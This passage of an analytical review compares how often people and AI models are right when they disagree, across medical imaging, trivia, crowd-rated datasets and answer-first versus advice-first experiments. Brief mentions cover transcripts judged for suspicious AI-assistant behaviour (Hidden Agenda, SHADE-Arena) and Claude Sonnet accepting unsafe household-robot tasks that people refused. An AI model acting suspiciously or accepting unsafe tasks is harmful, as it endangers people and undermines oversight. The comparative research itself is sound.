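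The datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by contrast, favor the AI, because the researchers looked for tasks on which AI does much better than laypeople. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of the 952 test questions, and the majority of three raters was right on 49.9 percent. When exactly one of them was right, it was the model on about 266 questions (the 76 percent given earlier) and the raters on about 85. The model led clearly on six of the eight datasets, for example by about 43 to 12 on factual questions that call for a web search.

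The two exceptions are datasets of transcripts in which raters judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the 60 transcripts in Hidden Agenda, people were right 83.3 percent of the time and the model 81.7 percent, so people were right in one more disagreement than the model was. In SHADE-Arena, people and the model disagreed on about 38 of the 64 transcripts (60 percent), and the model was right in about 24 of those.

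The researchers also left a set of simple factual questions out of the 952 because the model had answered 98.3 percent of them correctly, making three mistakes in 180 test questions. People scored 81.7 percent on the same questions, so there were at most three that people got right and the model got wrong, and at least 30 that the model got right and people got wrong. On that set, the AI would have been right in more than nine disagreements in ten.

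AI may have influenced the human answers in either study. In the GPT-5-mini comparison, the researchers let raters search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. Shi and colleagues forbade outside help on the robot tasks, but they do not know what raters used on the other tasks. If some raters consulted a chatbot, their mistakes probably overlap more with the models' than unaided mistakes would.

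The two comparisons differ less on how often people were right when the AI was wrong, which was 37 percent of the time for Sonnet and 29 percent for GPT-5-mini. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports something similar for physicians and language models that diagnosed the same written cases. Most of the models did better than the average physician, but when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases. The tasks and scoring differ too much to assume the rate is always about a third, but the side that is wrong in most disagreements can still be right in many of the cases the other side gets wrong.

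A second AI model would often help less than a person would. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. People's correctness correlated with each model's at between 0.26 and 0.34, while the models' correctness correlated with one another's at between 0.66 and 0.84. Shi and colleagues found that committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

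### The same people against weaker and stronger models

Shi and colleagues also compared their committees with Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, and the table includes that comparison. The Qwen and single-rater rows cover only the test questions, about four fifths of the total, and come from the published accuracies.

| AI model | Human answer | Only AI right | Only people right | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
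| Qwen 3.5 9B | committee of three | 10.5% | 22.6% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | committee of three | 14.2% | 13.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | committee of three | 15.5% | 12.7% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one rater | 19.8% | 11.7% | 63% |

The first three rows use the same committee answers and differ only in the model, yet the AI's share rose from about a third to more than half. A quarter of the committees' wins over Qwen came from one set of search questions, on which Qwen scored 7.9 percent, but without that set Qwen's share would still be only 38 percent.

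A measured split therefore describes a particular model and goes out of date when a better one replaces it. If the committees stayed at 62.5 percent accuracy and a new model reached 80 percent, with the same correlation of 0.41 between their errors, the model would be right in about 83 percent of the cases where only one of them was right. The correlation might change as models improve, but even if the committees and the model were never both wrong, the model would still be right in about 65 percent of the cases where only one of them was right.

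### One reader or several

The last row of the table replaces the committee with a single rater. The average rater was right on about 59 percent of the test questions and the committee on 65 percent, because a vote cancels some of the mistakes that only one person makes. Switching to a single rater is enough to raise the AI's share from 55 to 63 percent. Most people who work with an AI advisor decide alone, so the single-rater figure fits their situation better.

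The size of the panel can reverse a finding. In an early version of Shi and colleagues' data, questions in one dataset had an average of 7.26 answers from unassisted people and about 3.15 from raters with AI help. The larger panel voted more accurately, which made unassisted people look better than they were and reversed the apparent effect of AI help. The researchers removed the extra answers.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) compared seven radiologists with a commercial AI tool on 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. The radiologists marked fractures without AI help. The tool's maker had not specifically trained it on patients with fragile bones. Counted fracture by fracture, the average radiologist was 76.3 percent accurate and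 the AI 65.2 percent.

Pauling and colleagues then picked out the 86 cases in which at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI. The majority was right in 76 of them, or 88 percent. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 cases and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24.

A single radiologist would not have beaten the AI nearly so often. With the two accuracies above and independent errors, one radiologist would be right in about 63 percent of disagreements, and in somewhat more if errors overlapped. Voting raises the figure by cancelling individual slips. The five-of-seven rule raises it further by dropping the cases on which the radiologists were split, which are likely to be the hard ones. Larger majorities were not always safer, however:

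| Radiologists against the AI | Cases | Radiologists right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 30 | 25 |
| 6 of 7 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 of 7 | 26 | 26 |

If the seven radiologists had made their mistakes independently of each other and of the AI, such majorities would have been right about 98 percent of the time. They were right less often because radiologists share some mistakes. In 7 of the 10 cases where the AI was right and the majority was wrong, at least five radiologists had seen a fracture that was not there.

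The study's answer key may also favour the radiologists slightly, because two experienced paediatric radiologists together decided which images showed fractures. They had clinical details and earlier images that the seven readers lacked, but the study would still have counted a mistake common to the whole profession as the right answer.

### Why the tally must come before the advice

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from raters who had AI help. In one method, the rater saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale, and then chose a final answer. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the committees' accuracy was 36.7 percent without help and 20.6 percent with it. On the questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help. The two effects nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy was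 62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it.

The other method had Gemini break a question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. On questions Gemini got wrong, raters were right 21.8 percent of the time with this help and 36.2 percent without it. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher with help, at 64.5 percent, because they did much better on the questions Gemini got right. The raters with and without help were different people and were not randomly assigned, so some of these differences may come from the raters. But it is hard to explain that way why accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong dropped by about 15 points with both methods.

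The help also changed the tally of who was right. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of all questions that only the committee got right fell from 12.7 to about 7 percent, and the share that only the model got right fell from 15.5 to about 11 percent. The AI's share of the cases that only one side got right rose from 55 to 60 percent. With Gemini's method, it fell from 52 to about 46 percent. A tally taken after people have seen advice can therefore be skewed toward either side, and it always leaves out the disagreements that the advice has already settled, rightly or wrongly.

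In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women. The radiologists first worked alone, then read the same images again after a month's break with an AI system's risk scores and heatmaps. The researchers then counted the readings on which radiologist and AI differed. The AI was right in 174 of 319 such readings for consultants (55 percent), 238 of 380 for senior residents (63 percent) and 560 of 838 for junior residents (67 percent).

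These counts must come from the session in which radiologists could see the AI's output, though Goh and colleagues do not say so. The four consultants made 1,000 readings of cancers between them and, with AI help, detected 705 (70.5 percent). The AI detected 157 cancers that they missed and missed 66 that they detected, so it must have detected 796, or 79.6 percent. The same calculation for the two groups of residents also gives 79.6 percent, as it should, since the AI and the mammograms were the same. With the detection rates from the session without AI, the calculation gives three different results for the same AI (77.6, 70.9 and 74.9 percent).

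These figures show the disagreements that remained after advice, and they probably understate how often the AI was right at first. Without help, the consultants were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, and both groups of residents were about 9 points less accurate. If we guess that radiologist and AI differed on a fifth of the unassisted readings, the AI would have been right in about 57 percent of those disagreements with consultants and nearly three quarters of those with residents. Both after advice and in this estimate for unassisted readings, the AI was right more often when it disagreed with less experienced readers.

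### How the mix of cases moves the split

Half of the 500 women in the Singapore study had cancer. Goh and colleagues chose that proportion to get precise results from a manageable number of images, but it strongly affects who appears to be right. The next table separates the cancers from the other cases. Its last column shows what the AI's share would be if 1 percent of the women had cancer, which is closer to the rate in screening.

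| Readers | Cancers: AI right / reader right | No cancer: AI right / reader right | AI's share in the study | AI's share with 1% cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 157 / 66 | 17 / 79 | 55% | 19% |
| Senior residents | 215 / 60 | 23 / 82 | 63% | 23% |
| Junior residents | 502 / 97 | 58 / 181 | 67% | 26% |

The AI was more likely than the radiologists to call a mammogram suspicious. When they disagreed, the AI was therefore usually right about women who had cancer and usually wrong about women who did not. When few of the cases are cancers, most disagreements are false alarms by the AI, so the radiologist is usually right. If enough of the cases were cancers, the AI would usually be right, even with no change in either's skill.

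The last column is only a rough projection. It assumes radiologists would read images the same way if cancers were rare. It also keeps the AI's cut-off for a suspicious image, which Goh and colleagues set by giving equal weight to the AI's detection rate among cancers and its rate of correct all-clears. A screening programme could choose a stricter cut-off, with fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. The tally also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one mistake each, although their consequences are very different.

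When every patient in a sample has cancer, false alarms are impossible, and an AI that marked every image as cancer would be right in every disagreement. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* used such a sample. It compares an AI system with radiologists' original readings of mammograms from 454 patients, all of whom had a new cancer in the other breast. Only the AI detected the cancer in 66 cases and only the radiologists in 38, so the AI was right in 63 percent of the disagreements. Results can be very different in routine work. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a reviewing radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of the 546 examinations where the AI and the report disagreed.

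The same reversal appears outside medicine. In one group of Shi and colleagues' household-robot tasks, people were right to refuse 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet was right to refuse only 2 that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right to accept 15 that people refused, and people were right to accept 1 that Sonnet refused. People were more cautious than Sonnet here, so they would be right in more of the disagreements if the set had more unsafe tasks, and in fewer if it had more safe ones.

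A decision-maker cannot use these patterns directly, because nobody knows in advance whether a woman has cancer or a task is unsafe. Sometimes, though, the AI's answer gives a clue to who is right. In one dataset, each question listed four statements about a culture and asked whether each was true. Exactly one was true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. When Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Someone who knew that usually only one statement was true could have used the number Sonnet marked to pick the right side about five times in six.

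## Experiments in which people answer first and then see the AI's advice

When an AI contradicts an answer people have already given, they usually keep their answer, whether or not it is right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. In 21 percent of cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and in 13 percent it disagreed and was wrong. People adopted the right advice 34 percent of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80 percent of the time.

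Out of 100 cases, these rates produce about 14 wrong refusals and fewer than 3 wrong switches. Part of the imbalance comes from people's reluctance to change their minds. The rest comes from the AIs' accuracy, which gave people more chances to wrongly refuse advice than to wrongly accept it. Someone who switched in half of all disagreements would still make 10.5 wrong refusals and 6.5 wrong switches.

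People with advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AIs were right 77 percent of the time on average, the advice still improved accuracy overall.

### What the pooled rates include

Only six of the ten datasets record whether people changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice. These six come from two skin cancer studies, a deepfake study, a study of rearrest predictions and two groups of endoscopists. In all of them, the same people judged each case first without advice and then with it. The endoscopists gave their second judgment at least two weeks after the first, so some of their apparent switches may come from seeing the video again rather than from the advice.

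In the other four datasets (beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and news headlines), one group worked without advice and another worked with it. Berger and colleagues estimated how often people switched to the AI's answer by comparing the two groups. If 40 percent of the unadvised group disagreed with the AI on a case and only 30 percent of the advised group did, they would estimate that a quarter of the possible switches had happened. If everyone in the unadvised group agreed with the AI, they recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although no switches were possible. This lowers the estimated acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice. The advised participants in these datasets also did not answer before seeing the advice, so the pooled rates come partly from experiments that were not answer-first.

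The AIs' accuracy was 87 percent on the hotel reviews, 78 to 84 percent on most other tasks, 67 percent on rearrest and 52 percent on the headlines. The headline advice came from ChatGPT 3.5, which was unsure about 65 percent of the true headlines. Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong, and did the same when the endoscopists' AI gave no definite diagnosis. Some of the "wrong advice" that people resisted was therefore inconclusive, so the 80 percent probably overstates how well people resist an AI that is confident but wrong.

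### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing answers that participants had already given without advice.

The simulated procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In disagreements where the AI was right, the tie-breaker sided with it 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people who received the same advice. Where the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for advised people. The procedure was more accurate overall because disagreements where the AI was right were more common.

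Tie-breakers do not seem to have been much better than advised people at telling who was right. They sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. For advised people, the rates were 34 and 20 percent, a difference of 14 points. Measured by d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, tie-breakers scored about 0.5 and advised people about 0.4. The two groups differ mainly in that tie-breakers have no earlier answer to defend.

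At the pooled rates, tie-breakers would settle about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, and so would always siding with the AI. Advised people would get between 17 and 18 right. The second person may still help in some tasks, since the procedure beat the AI alone in some datasets.

The procedure needs a second person to break the tie in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants, people did 1 to 3 points worse than they would have with advice. The procedure also did poorly on the hotel reviews when advised participants knew how accurate the AI was, because people judging those reviews alone were right only 51 percent of the time, little better than chance.

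### Trivia teams and their denominators

In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams took nearly all the right advice. The reported error rates are 3.9 percent for missed chances to be helped and 1.7 percent for giving up right answers, but neither is comparable with the rates above.

The 3.9 percent is 39 out of 998 decisions, and the 1.7 percent is 11 out of 666. Those denominators add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 such decisions the tournament produced. The published accuracies imply that teams were wrong at first in about 824 cases and that at least one of their two AI agents had the right answer in about 553 of these. If teams refused a correct answer in 39 of those 553 cases, the rate of wrong refusals was 7 percent. Gor and colleagues also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 percent of the time, which would put the rate at 5.6 percent.

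In 604 of the 666 cases behind the other rate, at least one agent backed the team's right answer. In the remaining 62, neither did, and teams gave up the right answer 8 times, or 12.9 percent. Gor and colleagues write that this error became more common when both agents agreed on a wrong answer. But their breakdown shows no such error in the 421 cases in which the team was right and the agents agreed with each other, so the agents must have given two different wrong answers in the 8 cases where teams gave up the right one.

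The reported switching rates are harder to explain. Teams supposedly switched 82 percent of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, and 45 percent of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. The 45 percent could fit with few missed chances if it includes teams that were already right, but this can't explain the 82 percent. In half of the cases where the agents agreed, the team was right from the start and did not switch, so the switching rate could not have exceeded 50 percent. The switching rates must come from some other selection of cases. The low rate of missed chances is easier to believe, because final accuracy was 81.7 percent and someone had offered the right answer in 81.2 percent of cases.

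The teams switched so readily mainly because they often had no answer they believed in. They were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases counted as wrong first answers, and in those cases they missed 1.1 percent of their chances to switch. When they were confident and wrong, they missed 16.9 percent. Their confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right, since 78 percent of their confident answers were correct, compared with only 4 percent of their unsure ones.

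Trivia may also make good advice unusually easy to recognise, because a player who cannot recall a name may know it is right on seeing it. One of the researchers coded the teams' reasons from video recordings. When agreement between the agents had not settled the answer, players relied on their own knowledge about three quarters of the time, and 91 percent of those choices were right. They rarely relied on the agents' stated confidence, and when they did, they were right 55 percent of the time. Teams also improved with practice. When the agents disagreed with each other, the share of cases in which teams picked the right agent rose from 27 to 75 percent over the tournament.

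The same players made worse decisions about agents when they had not yet seen the agents' answers. In another phase of the game, agents could answer on their own unless the team muted them. In hindsight, teams muted agents too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent, though the early mutings were further from the best moment, by about ten questions on average.

### Clinicians who have already made a diagnosis

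Clinicians reject far more correct advice than the trivia teams did. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. For half of the videos, each endoscopist first decided alone whether the lesion was cancerous or precancerous, then watched the video again with an AI system that marked suspicious areas.

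Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI guidance in 16 percent of all 1,034 decisions. In the 240 cases where the endoscopist was first wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopist stayed wrong 154 times (64 percent). In the 70 cases where the endoscopist was first right and the AI was wrong, the endoscopist switched 20 times (29 percent). According to the published counts, endoscopists changed 4 percent of their correct diagnoses to incorrect ones (31 of 710). The abstract gives this figure as 9 percent, which is actually the share of all changed diagnoses that had been correct and supported by the AI.

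The AI was right in 85 percent of these decisions, while the endoscopists were right in 69 percent before seeing its advice and 74 percent after. Roser and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who blindly trusted the AI would have been right in about another 16 percent of cases. This figure doesn't subtract the 5 percent of cases in which the endoscopists ended up right and the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points.

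Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their answers in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The 223 participants, who had 15 years of experience on average, each classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10 percent) where they were first wrong and the AI was right, and in 82 of the 569 cases (14 percent) where they were first right and the AI was wrong. The advice therefore produced a net gain of 57 correct answers in more than 5,000 decisions, which matches the reported improvement of 1 percentage point.

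The dermatologists were thus slightly more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice. Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists relied more on the advice when it was correct, but this effect is very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and is not supported by how often they switched their answers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, an earlier survey on melanoma images, reports that dermatologists switched their answers in 46 percent of the cases where they were wrong and the classifier was right. That is more than four times the rate in the newer experiment, which also tested dermatologists on a similar task.

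*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, combines four studies in which 330 clinicians assessed knee MRI scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. It reports each type of error as an odds ratio instead of a rate. The "self-anchoring" ratio compares refusing right advice with switching to it, and the "automation bias" ratio compares switching to wrong advice with keeping a right answer. A ratio above 1 means that the error was more common than the correct response. Across the four studies, the self-anchoring ratio was 2.00 and the automation bias ratio was 0.19, so clinicians refused right advice about twice as often as they took it, and took wrong advice about a fifth as often as they refused it.

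Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios partly because the formula for them uses every decision in a study, which they expect to make the estimates more precise. But including cases of agreement adds little precision to estimates of how clinicians handle disagreements. Readers can convert the ratios back into approximate error rates using the published share of decisions that clinicians changed.

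Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. They chose an AI that did well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images, getting 12 of 21 examinations right. After seeing its diagnosis, participants were 13.4 percentage points more accurate on the examinations it got right and 4.8 points less accurate on those it got wrong. These are net changes, so we can't calculate either error rate from them.

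### Both error rates side by side

Both error rates in the table count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice.

| Study | Wrong refusals | Wrong switches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 66% | 20% | 14 |
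| Gor and colleagues, trivia teams | 6–7% | 13% | about 80 |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | 64% | 29% | 7 |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 90% | 14% | −4 |
| Campagner and colleagues, knee MRI | about 86% | about 2% | 12 |
| Campagner and colleagues, heart traces | about 49% | about 24% | 27 |
| Campagner and colleagues, spinal X-rays | about 18% | about 17% | 65 |
| Campagner and colleagues, endoscopy | about 65% | about 18% | 17 |
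| *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* | 54% | – | – |
| Rainey and colleagues, limb X-rays | – | – | – |

The wrong-switch rate, which measures how often people give up a right answer, is fairly consistent across answer-first studies and never exceeds 29 percent. The wrong-refusal rate, which measures how often they keep a wrong answer, varies far more, from 6 to 90 percent. The two results with the best discrimination need some caution because the trivia teams often had no real first answer and the spinal X-ray study included only seven orthopaedists.

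### Why people keep their first answers

Sometimes people keep their answers for good reason. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists were right 79 percent of the time without help, and the simulated AI was right 80 percent of the time. Neither was much more likely to be right when they disagreed, so radiologists lost little accuracy by ignoring the advice. Campagner and colleagues recommend making such radiologists more aware of what the technology can do, but this AI was barely more accurate than they were.

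This defence is much weaker when the AI is clearly better, as in the Barrett's study. In the hotel review experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did 6.7 points worse than the tie-breaker procedure, while those who also saw a statement of the AI's accuracy did 6.0 points better, a difference of nearly 13 points. None of these participants had given a first answer, so attachment to one cannot explain why the first group used too little of the advice. The simpler explanation is that they did not realise how good it was.

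People also tend to keep answers they are confident in. The trivia teams refused right advice about 15 times as often when they were confident as when they were unsure. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9 and gave low ratings to the first answers they later changed, averaging 3.44 for wrong answers they corrected and 2.80 for right answers they changed to wrong ones. Keeping confident answers is sensible if they are more likely to be right, as they were for the trivia teams. But it leads people to refuse right advice when they are confident and wrong, and an AI can make this worse by giving the same wrong answer. Of the trivia teams' 39 wrong refusals, 20 came from just 31 cases in which one agent gave the team's own wrong answer and the other agent was right.

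People also know their own reasons better than the AI's. Several endoscopists could say only that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right". Among the trivia teams, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12 percent increase in how often players abandoned wrong answers. But explanations did not help in the knee MRI study, which suggests that missing reasons are not the main obstacle. For half of the scans, the radiologists saw both the AI's diagnosis and the areas that had influenced it. Their self-anchoring ratios were higher on those scans than on the rest, although the ratios are very uncertain.

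The steadiness of a heatmap can be a useful clue that people overlook. In the Barrett's study, the AI's marking of a suspicious area was sometimes steady and sometimes flickered on and off. The marking had been steady in 82 percent of cases where endoscopists corrected a mistake, but in only 38 percent of cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Endoscopists might have avoided some wrong switches by treating an unsteady marking as a sign of doubt. We can't tell how many without knowing how often the marking flickered over wrong advice that they rejected.

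### Whether experts discriminate better or only yield less

Experts may use AI advice better because they know more about the disputed cases, but an expert who simply distrusts AI will also reject more wrong advice. A study that counts only switches to wrong answers can't distinguish between these explanations. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with 50 general practitioners and an invented AI tool for skin lesions, has this limitation. Only 10 percent of the doctors correctly disagreed with the tool's wrong diagnoses. Those with knowledge of dermatology did better than the rest, but they may have been either better at judging the advice or more reluctant to follow it.

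The next table shows how often people with less and more experience followed right and wrong advice. The figures for heart traces, endoscopy and knee MRI are estimates from the odds ratios. Those for heart traces and knee MRI cover advice given without an explanation. The radiography figures are net changes in accuracy, as a share of the answers that could have changed.

| Task | Less experienced: follow right / wrong advice | d′ | More experienced: follow right / wrong advice | d′ |
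|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's oesophagus | 38% / 29% | 0.3 | 28% / 28% | 0.0 |
| Heart traces | 64% / 39% | 0.6 | 23% / 13% | 0.4 |
| Endoscopy videos | 38% / 23% | 0.4 | 35% / 18% | 0.5 |
| Knee MRI | 24% / 10% | 0.6 | 15% / 6% | 0.5 |
| Limb X-rays (net) | 23% / 16% | 0.3 | 30% / 6% | 1.0 |

In the first four rows, the more experienced clinicians followed less advice of both kinds, and their discrimination was about the same or worse. This pattern is clearest in the heart traces, where experts accepted both wrong and right advice about a third as often as novices, so their lower acceptance of wrong advice doesn't show better judgment. The individual figures are uncertain. For example, the Barrett's study had only four experts, who faced wrong advice against a right first answer 18 times. The endoscopy study was far larger, with 274 participants, and found almost no difference between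 specialists and trainees.

The radiographers are the exception. Qualified staff gained slightly more than students from right advice and lost less from wrong advice. They also reported changing their minds less often after seeing the AI's diagnosis, 19 percent of the time compared with 33 percent for students. This would mean that qualified staff were better at telling right advice from wrong, but the evidence is weak. Participants gave their first answers about single images and their final answers about whole examinations, and the qualified group made only 39 final decisions on examinations that the AI got wrong. The differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

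Studies that measure experience or skill in other ways mostly match the first four rows. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less, though the effect was tiny. When Berger and colleagues split participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy, they found no systematic difference in discrimination or in willingness to take advice, even though the least accurate third had the most to gain from it. Skill at trivia did not predict skill at using the agents. Teams in the middle of the range had the best balance of errors, while one strong team rejected too much advice and one weak team accepted too much.

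Experts still end up with more right answers than novices because they start with more. But in the Barrett's study, experts switched less than non-experts even though they had almost as much reason to switch. The AI was right in 76 percent of its disagreements with experts and 78 percent of those with non-experts.

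## Experiments in which the AI's advice comes before the person's own answer

In the answer-first studies, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice in at most 29 percent of cases. In studies that showed the advice from the start, people accepted roughly 50 to 80 percent of wrong advice. Part of this difference arises because the advice-first figures usually include people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

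Counting is only part of the explanation. Seeing the advice first may also change how people decide, and the two kinds of study tend to use different tasks and AI systems.

### Experiments that randomise the order

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by giving two randomly assigned groups the same task and the same AI, and varying only when the advice appears. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 online participants to predict whether offenders would be arrested again within three years. Each participant judged 25 offenders with help from a statistical tool that was right about two thirds of the time. One group saw the tool's risk estimate next to the offender's profile. The other answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer.

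The order made almost no difference to the yes-or-no predictions. Participants disagreed with the tool in 34.6 percent of cases in both groups, and accuracy was 57.4 percent with the advice first and 57.6 percent with the answer first. Participants also estimated the risk as a percentage, and the answer-first group ended up closer to the tool. Its estimates differed from the tool's by an average of 18.8 points before revision and 13.3 points afterwards, compared with 16.1 points in the advice-first group. Perhaps people who get a second chance to answer feel they ought to change their answer.

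The same experiment shows that a study can report high acceptance of wrong advice even when the advice hardly changes people's answers. The published accuracies imply that final predictions in both groups matched about 62 percent of the tool's wrong predictions. But in the answer-first group, people's first answers already matched the tool's predictions in 61.7 percent of all cases, and seeing its estimate raised this to only 65.4 percent. Even if the whole increase came from cases where the tool was wrong, it would account for only about 11 of the 62 percentage points.

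The two groups' equal accuracy is weak evidence that order never matters, because the timing of a tool's advice can't have much effect on people who barely use it. Participants saw the tool's percentage but not a yes-or-no recommendation, and they spent a median of ten seconds on each case. Guo and colleagues also found that the best score a rational decision-maker could reach differed between the two groups, so equal accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that both used the advice equally well.

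Order mattered more in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their answers. Whether the AI was right or wrong, they agreed with it less often than those who saw its output from the start. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but showing its output first improved their accuracy only marginally because they also followed more of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made almost no difference.

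The same paper summarises earlier experiments with laypeople in which answering first also helped, though the results don't suggest a large effect. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first. Green and Chen found that answering first improved predictions slightly.

Seeing the AI's advice first may help when the AI is good. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the chatbot from the start scored 85 percent, and those who consulted it after answering scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher. However, the two groups got somewhat different advice. In the answer-first group, the chatbot received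 the doctor's answers along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that these influenced its analysis.

Advice can also shape how people read other evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading an AI summary and a set of user reviews. The summary had more influence on their ratings when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. The task had no right answer, so the result shows that early advice can sway people, but not that it leads them to wrong answers.

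People accepted 20 percent of the wrong advice in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. None of these experiments shows that giving the advice first could alone raise that share to 80 percent.

### A chatbot that is wrong on half the puzzles

The 80 percent figure comes from three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants tried to solve logic puzzles that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. The chatbot was wrong roughly half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

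Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed more than 90 percent of its right answers and about 80 percent of its wrong ones. Accuracy was about 46 percent without a chatbot, 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong.

The chatbot did not mislead 80 percent of the people who followed its wrong answers. Without help, people got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer may often have been the one they would have given anyway. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, which is about a third of the answers that people would otherwise have got right.

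The accuracy figures and the 80 percent also cover different sets of puzzles, because the accuracy figures must include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't open it. Wharton Executive Education describes the accuracy figures as results for people who consulted the AI, but that can't be correct. If 80 percent of those people adopted a wrong answer, at most 20 percent could have been right, not 31.

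Shaw and Nave report that participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. If the share was 55 percent and participants did as well as the unaided group on the rest, their accuracy on the puzzles where they consulted it would be 92 percent when it was right and 19 percent when it was wrong. These figures fit the reported rates at which participants followed its advice. Wrong advice would have reduced the number of right answers on the puzzles where they consulted it by nearly 60 percent. This is a rough estimate, since people probably opened the chat for the puzzles they found hardest.

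The acceptance rate for wrong answers in these experiments is also reported as 73 percent, which is probably an average across all three. In the third experiment, participants without incentives rejected 20 percent of the wrong advice, while those who received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback rejected 42 percent. Acceptance was therefore at most 80 percent in one group and 58 percent in the other, which would bring the overall average below the 80 percent in the first experiment.

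People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while people who enjoyed thinking problems through, or who did better on reasoning tests, rejected more of them.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The eight patterns apply only when a person has a first answer, and often people have none. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

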